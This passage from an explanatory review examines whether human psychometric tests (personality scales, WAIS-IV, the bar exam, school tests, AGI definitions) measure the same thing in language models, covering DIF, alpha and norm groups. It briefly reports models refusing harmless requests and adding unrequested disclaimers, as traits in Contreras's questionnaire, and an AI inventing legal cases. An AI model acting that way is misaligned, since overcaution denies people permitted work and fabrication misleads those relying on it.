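Work engagement, the scale with the highest average φ, provides much weaker evidence than work performance. Ten models were within the range of chance on work engagement, including Nemotron 3 Super, whose φ of 0.856 just passes the conventional threshold. On work performance, all 30 models for which the analysis found a solution were clearly above chance, and they reproduced much of the human grouping. The wording may have made this easier, because one of the three subscales covers counterproductive behaviour, which is easy to tell apart from doing one's job well.

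A result within the range of chance does not prove that the structure is different, because when shuffled loadings already reach 0.73, a real resemblance is hard to distinguish from chance. A φ of 1 would not establish metric invariance either. Loadings of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 are perfectly congruent with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but with the first set a one-unit difference in the trait changes the answers half as much. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried a formal invariance test but left it out of their results because the factor models did not converge reliably.

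Other studies have found that loadings or discriminations differ between humans and models. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* cites Johnson and colleagues (2025), who found that model-generated answers to new items on a social-emotional scale produced much higher discriminations than human answers. It also cites Cipriani and colleagues (2025), who found that simulated answers partly reproduced the structure of human answers at group level, but not the distribution of individual scores.

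### Why consistent answers do not show invariance

Llama 2 had the highest α in the BFI-2 table and the worst fit to one factor per trait. Both can be true because α depends on how strongly the items correlate on average, not on which items correlate with which. Suppose a scale has two groups of six items, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between groups. The average correlation is 0.57, which gives an α of 0.94, even though the scale measures two things.

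A high Cronbach's α does not show what the items have in common. If models differ mainly in how readily they claim to have feelings, their scores on the items of an emotion scale will correlate positively, and the high α will measure how consistently they make such claims.

The formula for k items shows what else α leaves out:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

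α depends on the responses only through their variances. If every simulated respondent chose one category higher than a person with the same trait level would, the variances and α would stay the same, but scalar invariance would fail completely. α would also stay the same if all the variances were halved, because it depends on their ratio.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* reports a similar result. It compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas, all played by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on seven questions about computer skills and seven about mobile devices. Answers ranged from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). On the computer questions, α was 0.965 for people and 0.944 for the personas. On the mobile questions, it was 0.938 for people and 0.937 for the personas.

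The answers themselves were very different. People chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers about computers, and the personas in 0.2%. For mobile devices, the shares were 13.7% and 0.3%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest category for all seven computer skills, while none of the personas did.

On the computer questions, the sum of the item variances for the personas was 0.45 times the human value, and the variance of their total score was 0.41 times the human value. The ratio of the first quantity to the second, which is used to calculate α, is about 0.173 for people and therefore 0.173 × 0.45/0.41 = 0.190 for the personas. This lowers α only from 0.965 to about 0.945.

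A narrower range of skill would normally lower α more than this, by about 0.055 in the researchers' simulations. The model's answers were also more predictable than people's, which offset much of that drop. When the researchers ran 200 personas three times, each persona's answers varied only about a third as much as the human-based model predicted. The high consistency therefore resulted partly from this difference between the personas and people.

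The researchers also found DIF in individual items. Relative to the other skills, scanning for malware was 1.8 logits harder for the personas than for people. In a further experiment, they told the model about each persona's devices and internet use. For 25 personas who had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category in 17% of answers about computers and the second-lowest in 75%. Real people who reported the same chose the lowest in 78%. The model seems to translate the same circumstances into a different answer, which is a failure of scalar invariance if the personas and the people are equally unskilled. (This is a small group, and the study covers only one model and one questionnaire.)

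On the attitudes to change scale, all 37 models in the Lithuanian audit had an α within 0.08 of the human value of 0.92, but only 16 had loadings that resembled the human ones more closely than expected by chance. A simple classifier could also distinguish each model's answers from people's almost perfectly.

Relying on α can lead to a worse test. In the Korean study, a publisher who piloted the computer questions only on the personas would have seen a consistent scale with a category the personas rarely used, and would probably have merged the two lowest categories. Merging them would have nearly doubled the share of real people with the lowest possible score, to about a quarter.

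## What happens to IQs, percentiles and other human-normed claims when items work differently?

An IQ or percentile turns a test score into a position among people. If the items work the same way for a model as for people, that position also suggests what else the model can do. If they don't, the position describes only the score and partly reflects which items the publisher happened to include.

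### One set of answers, three IQs

Take the model that passed an easy, a medium and a hard item 73% of the time each. Its estimated ability was 0, 1 or 2, depending on which item served as the anchor. On a scale where people have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an IQ is 100 + 15θ. The table gives the resulting IQs and percentiles, with the pass rates of a person who has the same IQ:

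| Anchor item | θ | IQ | Percentile | Person passes easy item | Person passes medium item | Person passes hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 100 | 50th | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Medium | 1 | 115 | 84th | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Hard | 2 | 130 | 98th | 95% | 88% | 73% |

About half of people score at least as high as a model with an IQ of 100, and about one person in 44 scores at least as high as a model with an IQ of 130. No row in the table describes a person who answers as the model does. A person with an IQ of 130 does as well as the model on the hard item but would rarely fail the easy one, which the model fails more than a quarter of the time.

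Test publishers usually convert the total score without explicitly choosing an anchor. The model's expected score is 2.19 out of three, the same as for a person with θ = 1.15, so this method gives it an IQ of about 117. That IQ also depends on the items. If the publisher replaces the hard item with a second easy one, and the model still passes each item 73% of the time, its IQ falls to about 106. It rises to about 126 if the publisher instead replaces the easy item with a second hard one.

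DIF tests cannot detect a shift that affects every item, but such a shift still changes a model's IQ. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of one logit and every item is 0.64 logits easier for models, a model of average human ability gets an IQ of almost 110, at the 74th percentile.

### Wechsler scores for ten models

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a widely used IQ test that a psychologist gives to one person at a time. Its fourth edition, the WAIS-IV, has four index scores, for verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed. Each uses the same scale as an IQ. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of the test to ten models and compared them with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. These are the scores of eight of them:

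| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 | 139 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The working memory scores would put most of these models in the top 0.1% of people. But the models took a slightly different test. In one part, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. The models received the digits as text, so they only had to copy them. All ten, including the small Gemini Nano, repeated the maximum of nine digits, as do 17.5% of people in the age group. A person who could read the digits off a card would also do very well, but the score would not be evidence of an exceptional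 memory.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of these conversions gave the models an advantage. Others may have held the models back, because the researchers kept instructions such as "Listen" and some models replied that they could not hear. Both kinds of change alter what an item demands, so the human norms no longer apply to it straightforwardly.

The researchers could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model because it requires all four indices. They left out the processing speed tests, in which people mark or copy symbols under a time limit, because they saw no way to follow the standard procedure. They also left out a task with physical blocks, but the test's rules allow a substitute for it.

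Averaging the three available indices instead would be misleading. GPT-4o's average is 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person, but none of its three scores is near 116. In people, the indices are positively correlated. If verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.6, people with GPT-4o's verbal score of 141 would average 125 on perceptual reasoning, with a standard deviation of 12, whereas GPT-4o scored 58.

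The same problem can occur within a single index. Gemini Nano scored at the 99.9th percentile on general knowledge questions and at the 0.1th on explaining how two words are alike. Its verbal comprehension index was 89, which would be slightly below average for an adult. The index is useful for people because few have such uneven results.

The low perceptual scores are also hard to interpret, because the models may have reasoned poorly about shapes or may have misread the pictures. Four of the six models that took these tests scored within two points of the lowest possible index score, which is about 50, so their errors show little about which items were harder for them.

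### What the 2026 follow-up measured

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, report WAIS-IV results again, with perceptual reasoning mostly below the 1st percentile. A reader could easily take this for a finding about current models. However, the results cover six models from the earlier study, and the scores are almost identical. (The only difference in the index scores is that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus have swapped 52 and 50 for perceptual reasoning. The scores on the individual tests fit the 2024 version.)

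Newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took a different test, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark. Despite its name, it has no human norms, and its scores are percentages of correct answers. Its items resemble those of the WAIS-IV but go far beyond human limits, with strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters to remember.

One part of the AIQ helps with the question of whether models misread pictures. It has 39 problems about balancing shapes on scales, and a second set that uses the same mathematics but describes the scales in words:

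| Gemini version | Described in words | Shown as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% |
| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, the pictures made the problems about 1.4 logits harder. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues see such gaps as a sign of an architectural bias towards language. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one problem in each format, so whatever caused the gap did not prevent later versions from closing it, at least on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored only about 80% on completing visual patterns and on finding what is missing from a picture.

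No people took either version, so the size of the DIF is unknown. It is smaller than 1.4 logits if pictures also make these problems harder for people, and larger if pictures make them easier.

The vocabulary part of the AIQ hints at another difference. People generally find rare words harder to define than common ones, but the models defined both about equally well. However, every Gemini version got at least 95% of the vocabulary items right, which left little room for any pattern to appear.

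### When two formulas disagree by 40 points

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) reports overall IQs for models, ranging from 85 to 121. Gemini 2.5 Flash's IQ was 121 (92nd percentile) when calculated from its raw score and 81 (10th percentile) when calculated using item response theory.

Reddy's data do not support the conclusion that human intelligence tests are fundamentally incompatible with language models, because the results look wrong for simpler reasons. A second AI model rated GPT-5's answers higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's in all four areas tested. Yet GPT-5 has an IQ of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 121, which cannot happen if both scores go through the same conversion. Four of the eight models also have an IQ of exactly 85, 100 or 115 by both methods. These values are the average and one standard deviation either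 side of it, and may be defaults.

The paper's account of how it scored the knowledge questions is also inconsistent. In its example, a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" gets no credit, because the answer must match exactly. But according to its tables, every model scored 100% on these questions under that rule. The paper also doesn't describe a human sample that could have provided the average and standard deviation. The study is therefore weak evidence about invariance, though it shows how easily a formula can produce an IQ from almost any data.

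### The bar exam: one score, four percentiles

A percentile can also mislead because the analyst chose the wrong comparison group, which is a separate problem from invariance. The best-known case involves the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed the exam with a score in the 90th percentile, and OpenAI also publicised the figure.

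Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

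Most people who take the exam in February have failed it before, so it is easier to rank highly among them. For first-time test takers, Martínez used the official average of 287.6 and estimated the spread from pass rates in New York. The percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34. GPT-4 is then 10.4/34 = 0.31 standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile. About 30% of first-time takers score below 270, the usual pass mark. Without them, GPT-4 is ahead of (62 − 30)/70, or about 45%, of those who passed. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

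According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject this conclusion. Each percentile reflects a different comparison, so there is no single right one. But "better than 90% of test takers" misleads most readers, who will think of typical law graduates.

None of these corrections tests whether the questions work the same way for GPT-4 and law graduates. If training on legal texts made every question easier for GPT-4 than for a graduate with the same understanding of law, all four percentiles would be too high as measures of ability. Better data about graduates can fix a badly chosen norm group, but would not remove this error from the percentiles.

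GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and 140 on the essays, while first-time takers average about 144 on both. This gap is weak evidence of DIF on its own, because people's scores also differ between the halves. If the two halves correlate at 0.7 among people, about 9% of them would have at least as large a gap in the same direction. The essay score is also uncertain. Martínez points out that the graders were lawyers without reported training in bar exam grading, and that they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers instead of using the official grading guidelines.

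The prompt mattered about as much as the norm group, so a percentile describes a model's performance with a particular prompt. GPT-4's multiple-choice result was at the 64th percentile of first-time takers when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and at the 87th when the prompt included worked examples and other guidance.

### School tests and difficulties borrowed from pupils

Some researchers estimate a model's percentile with item response theory instead of looking up its total score in a norm table. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from an assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They calculated each question's difficulty from the share of pupils who got it right, then used these difficulties to estimate the models'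 abilities.

According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, strong models reach the 95th to 99th percentile. This is true of mathematics and most reading results, but under the ordinary prompt no model got above the 87th percentile in grade 12 reading.

These percentiles depend on an assumption about how widely pupils' abilities vary, because the published data give only the share of pupils who chose each answer. Srivatsa and colleagues set the standard deviation to one logit, which puts OpenAI's o3-mini, at 2.3 logits above average in grade 4 mathematics, at the 99th percentile. If the true standard deviation were 1.5 logits, the same 2.3 logits would put it at about the 94th. As with the bar exam, better data about people could settle this.

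The method also assumes that each question is as hard for a model as for pupils, which the researchers did not test. They removed all questions with diagrams, tables or pictures. If the remaining questions worked the same way for everyone, the removal would not matter, since any set of questions would give the same ability estimate apart from chance. But if questions with pictures are harder for models than for equally able pupils, removing them raises the models' percentiles.

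The results suggest that the assumption fails. Pupils in grade 12 know far more mathematics than those in grade 4, so a test taker whose ability stays the same must rank lower among the older pupils. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was at the 64th percentile in both grades. If the older pupils were on average just one standard deviation ahead, the model should have dropped to about the 26th percentile.

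With 82 questions in one grade and 61 in the other, chance could move each percentile by up to about 20 points, which is probably not enough to explain the difference. It seems that the grade 12 questions were easier for Mistral-7B, relative to the grade 4 ones, than they are for people. (The text of the paper gives Mistral-7B different percentiles from the table, 38th in grade 4 and 41st in grade 12, but they show the same pattern.)

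### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Other scales use people to measure the tasks rather than to provide a norm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. It then reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The calculation resembles an item response curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty b.

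This avoids the problem of choosing a norm group, because the result is not a rank among people. But it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. A task can take a person all day because it is intricate or because it is repetitive, and these may be different problems for a model. In the puzzle study described earlier, human and model effort agreed fairly well within each kind of puzzle, but the kinds that took people more effort tended to take models less.

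Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours on one kind of task and 15 minutes on another, and that within each kind, its odds of success fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the human time doubles. If tasks of every length are split equally between the two kinds, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans one hour. That time horizon rises to about 2.6 hours if three quarters of the tasks are of the first kind, and falls to 23 minutes if three quarters are of the second.

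Comparisons over time are less sensitive to the mix of tasks. If a later model doubles its horizon on both kinds of task, the overall horizon also doubles, whatever the proportions. But if progress is faster on one kind, the measured growth depends on the share of those tasks in the test.

### A definition of AGI built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed over decades of factor analysis. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted areas, such as working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

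GPT-5's score of 57% is a weighted share of tasks, so it does not mean the 57th percentile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average and proposes a different measure. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for a zero elsewhere. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

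GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every area, so it counts as an improvement under any set of positive weights. The size of the improvement depends on the weights, and a theory of how abilities group in people does not show which weights suit a model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, rates this definition highly, partly because it draws on a century of test construction. But psychologists did that work on people. They found that certain tasks group together as working memory, and researchers would have to show that the same grouping holds in models. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to test the underlying abilities directly, so that a model cannot make up for a weakness with another strategy. But a task that tests memory in people may only test whether a model can copy, as the digit strings in the Wechsler test show.

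The definition has a more modest use that avoids this problem. A score of zero for long-term memory storage means the model failed those tasks, whatever we call the ability behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition as requiring parity across the full profile, so a single zero rules out AGI. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a model may rely on prompting to reach the required level.

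### Which statements need invariance?

Many statements about test results are safe even if every item has DIF. The table lists some common ones, from the least demanding to the most:

| Statement about a model | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It solved 90% of these items | The scoring is correct |
| It would solve about 90% of new items like these | The new items come from the same source, and the model had not seen the old ones |
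| Its score is higher than 98% of people's scores | The norm group and test conditions are suitable |
| It is as able as the top 2% of people | The items work the same way for the model and for people, or there is good reason to trust the anchor |
| It will do other tasks as well as the top 2% of people | The line above, and the ability is related to those other tasks in the same way in models as in people |

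The third and fourth statements are easy to confuse. If the grading was sound, GPT-4 did score higher than 62% of first-time test takers. But that score supports the claim that GPT-4 knows more law than 62% of them only if the exam works the same way for GPT-4 as for human test takers.

The last statement is the one most readers care about. When a person does well on a bar exam, we assume they can also read a short contract without inventing a clause. The exam doesn't test this, but people with that much legal knowledge can usually do it. For a model, testing the contract task directly is safer because it requires no assumption about what people and models have in common.

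People make this kind of inference from single answers too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people update their beliefs about what a model can do after seeing some of its answers. These generalisations were predictable but did not always match how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to use them for.

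The model with the three items shows how this can happen. Suppose a user sees that it passes the hard item 73% of the time. People at that level pass 95% of easy items, and the user expects the model to do the same. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 10. Over 100 easy items, the user expects to gain 95 − 50 = 45 points. The model passes only 73, so the user loses 270 − 73 = 197 points. If a weaker model had failed the hard item, the user would have done the easy items without AI and lost nothing.

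The study looked only at how people generalise on average, and individuals may differ. People's expectations may also become more accurate as they gain experience with the models.

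## Must items work the same way before people and models can be compared?

Researchers disagree about this. Some would stop giving human tests to AI models, while others hope that better tests, or a scale not tied to any particular group, will make the comparison valid. A few deny that group comparisons need invariance.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, imagine attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. In their view, researchers make a similar "ontological error" when they read a model's score on a human test as the amount of some human trait. The argument runs roughly as follows:

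1. A test begins with a theory about people, for example that their personalities differ along five traits.
2. Its authors write items for a defined population, give them to a sample, and keep the items whose answers vary together as the theory predicts.
3. A score tells us how someone will behave elsewhere because these relationships hold throughout that population.
4. Language models do not come from that population, so the relationships may not hold for them.
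5. Until someone has repeated the checks with models, we have no grounds for reading a model's score as a measure of the trait.

Sühr and colleagues distinguish a population mismatch from a construct mismatch. In a population mismatch, the trait might exist in models, but the items relate to it differently. For example, they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and estimated that open-mindedness accounted for about 6% of the variance in its answers to an item about inventiveness, compared with 36% in people. (This is weak evidence, because it again comes from repeated runs of one model.)

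A construct mismatch means that researchers are looking for the wrong trait. Extraversion, for example, summarises how people with bodies and social lives behave, but models may vary in entirely different ways. Data from more models can help with a population mismatch, because analysts can use them to re-estimate the item parameters, but a construct mismatch requires a new theory.

A critic can accept all five steps and still reject the conclusion, because the need for evidence of invariance is a reason to collect it, not to stop testing. The construct mismatch also seems much less serious for a chemistry exam than for a personality test, since a calculation has the same right answer whoever does it. Sühr and colleagues would partly agree, because they accept benchmarks as a way to rank models and track progress. They object to treating a good result as a sign of human-like intelligence or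 competence. Their example of misplaced trust is three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up.

Sühr and colleagues propose tests designed for AI, but a new test also needs a population to calibrate it on, and they list the choice of that population among the open problems. They doubt that invariance holds even between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so a model could gain 10 percentage points in law, lose 50 in chemistry and still have a slightly higher total.

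### What a questionnaire written for models gives up

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire of this kind. Its 300 items cover things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Contreras kept 100 of the items, which formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

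The factors from half of the runs closely matched those from the other half (Tucker's φ of at least 0.957). But both halves come from the same 25 models, so this mostly shows that the models answer consistently. Contreras also repeated the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time, which is a harder test. Nearly all the results stayed similar, except that the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (φ = 0.611).

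The questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated on average only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. Only verbosity showed some agreement (0.40), and its confidence interval includes zero. Using traits chosen for models was therefore not enough to make their self-descriptions informative, though this finding may not extend to ability tests.

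Contreras also gives up any human reference point. People took part only as raters, and the published comparisons place each model relative to the other 24. Suppose a model scores 3.5 on guardedness when the average is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. It is then one standard deviation above average. If a newer set of models averages 3.8 with the same spread, the same model will be 0.6 standard deviations below average without having changed. Relative scores may be enough for someone choosing between models, but an employer can't use them to judge whether a model is more cautious than the person who does the job now.

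### Shorter tests and a shared definition

Length is a practical obstacle to comparing models with people, because AI benchmarks often contain thousands of questions and few people will answer them all. Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, used the answers of 591 language models to shorten three benchmarks to about 60 questions each: HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday description continues), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The short versions were highly consistent (coefficients of 0.96 to 0.99 on a measure similar to α), and their scores correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full versions. Gignac and Ilić expect such tests to allow direct comparisons between AI and people.

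These figures all describe models. An item that separates strong models from weak ones may be easy for nearly all people, or hard for them for a different reason, and high consistency among models would not reveal this. The short tests make it practical to check. Five hundred people could each answer 60 questions, and 591 models are nominally enough even for Bechger and Maris's demanding pairwise test, although many of the models are probably related.

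The construct mismatch between people and models remains a problem, which Gignac and Szodorai (2024) try to avoid in *Defining intelligence* by defining human and artificial intelligence in parallel. They define both as the maximal capacity to complete a new, standardised task that has agreed right answers, whether through perception and thought, as in people, or through computation, as in artificial systems. Under this definition, a model can have the ability even if its internal workings are quite different from a person's.

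Gignac and Szodorai hold that a task measures intelligence only if it is new to whoever takes the test. If a model has practised similar questions in training, they would call its performance achievement or expertise. They concluded in 2024 that there was more evidence for these in AI than for intelligence, though models' later results on unpublished games may have weakened that conclusion. Their condition matters for invariance because the same question can be new to a person and familiar to a model. It is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data and newness is a matter of degree.

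### One scale for people, animals and machines

Another group of researchers wants a scale that is not tied to any population. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo responded to the psychologist Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests. In *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda proposed "universal psychometrics", which would cover any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid.

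In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) says that human psychometrics works because it is so specialised for humans. A universal test would instead generate tasks and adapt them to the test taker. He also notes the concern that such artificial tasks lack the rich interaction and social behaviour expected in an intelligence test.

The more recent version works with ordinary questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that rate, from 0 to 5 or more, how much an item demands of a test taker in areas such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural sciences. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. We should expect a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales to fail an item that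 demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science items right and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest items many times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding new models to the comparison would not change its ability either. This partly solves the problem of a model's IQ depending on the choice of items.

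However, the rubric levels now serve as the anchor items. The method assumes that a level-3 question makes the same demand on a person as on a model, and that the 18 scales include everything that makes questions hard for either. If an irrelevant detail in an item misleads models more than people and none of the rubrics accounts for it, the item still has DIF.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, have since tried to tie the levels to the whole world's population. If a share p of all people would get an item right, its level is

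L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers give a language model the results of an existing sample, describe who was in it, and ask what share of the world's population would succeed.

To check this method, the researchers had five language models estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of public reasoning questions, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's own results were used as the estimate. On TIMSS, an international school test, the estimates correlated with the full sample's results at about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have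 made the estimates worse. Estimating results for all of humanity requires extrapolating much further than either of these tests did.

The calibration also suggests that equal levels on different scales differ greatly in how hard they are for people. Going up one level divides the share of people who succeed by about 5 for knowledge and by about 32 for the volume of work in a task, but hardly changes it for comprehension. Going up three levels in knowledge therefore reduces the share about 130-fold, while a high level on the comprehension scale is weak evidence of how rare the ability is among people.

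Romero and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that difficulty works differently in people and AI. They reply that the errors of people and AI are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. But a correlation can be high even when many items have large DIF. The second objection is that it is circular to build a scale on people and then measure people with it. They compare this to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length and then measuring other objects with it. This seems to answer the objection about circularity. But a ruler works because its length stays the same whatever object one measures, and whether a rubric level is equally stable between people and models still needs to be tested.

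### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Survey researchers have argued for years about whether failed invariance should rule out comparing countries. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much non-invariance arises arithmetically, because when a group's average is near the end of a closed scale, its answers bunch together and have little room to correlate. They object to methodologists who treat non-invariance as a sure sign that people in different cultures understand the items differently.

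If an ability item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0 for everyone, the chance of a right answer rises by about 0.25 per unit of ability near θ = 0, but by only about 0.05 near θ = 3, where nearly everyone passes. A linear factor analysis of two groups at these ability levels would therefore find very different loadings, even though the item has the same response curve in both.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert stand by their argument in *Against the Mainstream* and direct it mainly at standard multi-group factor analysis.

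The argument is a good reason to distrust linear analyses that compare people and models on questionnaires where the model nearly always picks the same end of the scale. It is much weaker for exams, because the usual DIF methods for right and wrong answers already allow for curves that flatten near 0% and 100%.

Welzel and colleagues would also give more weight to whether scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) replies that scores can pass this check and still be systematically biased, and Meuleman and colleagues add that such checks themselves assume comparability. Suppose scores on a coding test correlate at 0.8 with success at real repairs, both among people and among models. People who score 60 might still complete 70% of repairs, and models with the same score only 40%. Anyone who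 took equal scores to mean equal success at repairs would then be wrong by 30 percentage points, despite the strong correlation in each group.

Researchers can get around this with AI by giving people and models with equal test scores the same repairs and counting how many each completes. Surveys of values seldom allow such a check. If the counts agree, the test supports comparisons for that kind of repair, whether or not it measures the same trait in both.

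The dispute is also about what a score is. Welzel and colleagues treat their value scales as formative, meaning that researchers define the score as a combination of chosen parts, much as statisticians define a cost-of-living index. No single trait has to produce the answers, so the items need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Meuleman and colleagues reject this description of value measurement. A formative approach may suit some AI benchmarks, such as a list of office tasks weighted by how often they occur, but it doesn't suit an IQ score, because people who quote one want to know about an underlying ability.

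The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke also deny that valid comparisons require invariance. An item that works differently in one group may still belong to what the test is supposed to cover, and an analyst who removes it for statistical reasons changes what the groups are compared on. The usual objection is that keeping such items makes the result depend on how many there are. For a school exam, the curriculum can settle that number. People and AI models have no common curriculum, so the objection is harder to answer in their case.

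### What happens when analysts delete the items with DIF

Deleting the flagged items is the simplest repair. It assumes that the analysis flagged the right ones and that the rest still cover the subject. On the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues gave to students and chatbots, logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 items. The published pass rates show what deleting them would do:

| Items counted | Students' average | Chatbots' average | Chatbots' lead |
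|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% | 5 points |
| The ten flagged items | 69% | 66% | −3 points |
| The other 12 | 73% | 85% | 12 points |

The chatbots' lead more than doubles on the shorter test. That test leaves out the two items with particle diagrams, on which the chatbots did much worse than the students, and the question about salt, on which they did much better. It is a fairer test of chemistry only if chemistry includes neither reading such diagrams nor avoiding misconceptions like the one behind the salt question, and a teacher might well dispute that.

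Deleting every item with DIF removes information that many readers want. If the remaining items are equally discriminating and none has DIF, people and models can differ only by the same amount on every item. Such a test cannot show that models are relatively better at one kind of question and worse at another, because that pattern is DIF.

### Anchors, extra abilities and joint calibration

With partial invariance, the flagged items stay in the test with separate parameters for people and models. This is the better choice for describing how people and models differ, but the overall comparison still assumes that the anchors are free of DIF. With the 12 unflagged chemistry items as anchors, the chatbots would be well ahead, as they are when the flagged items are deleted.

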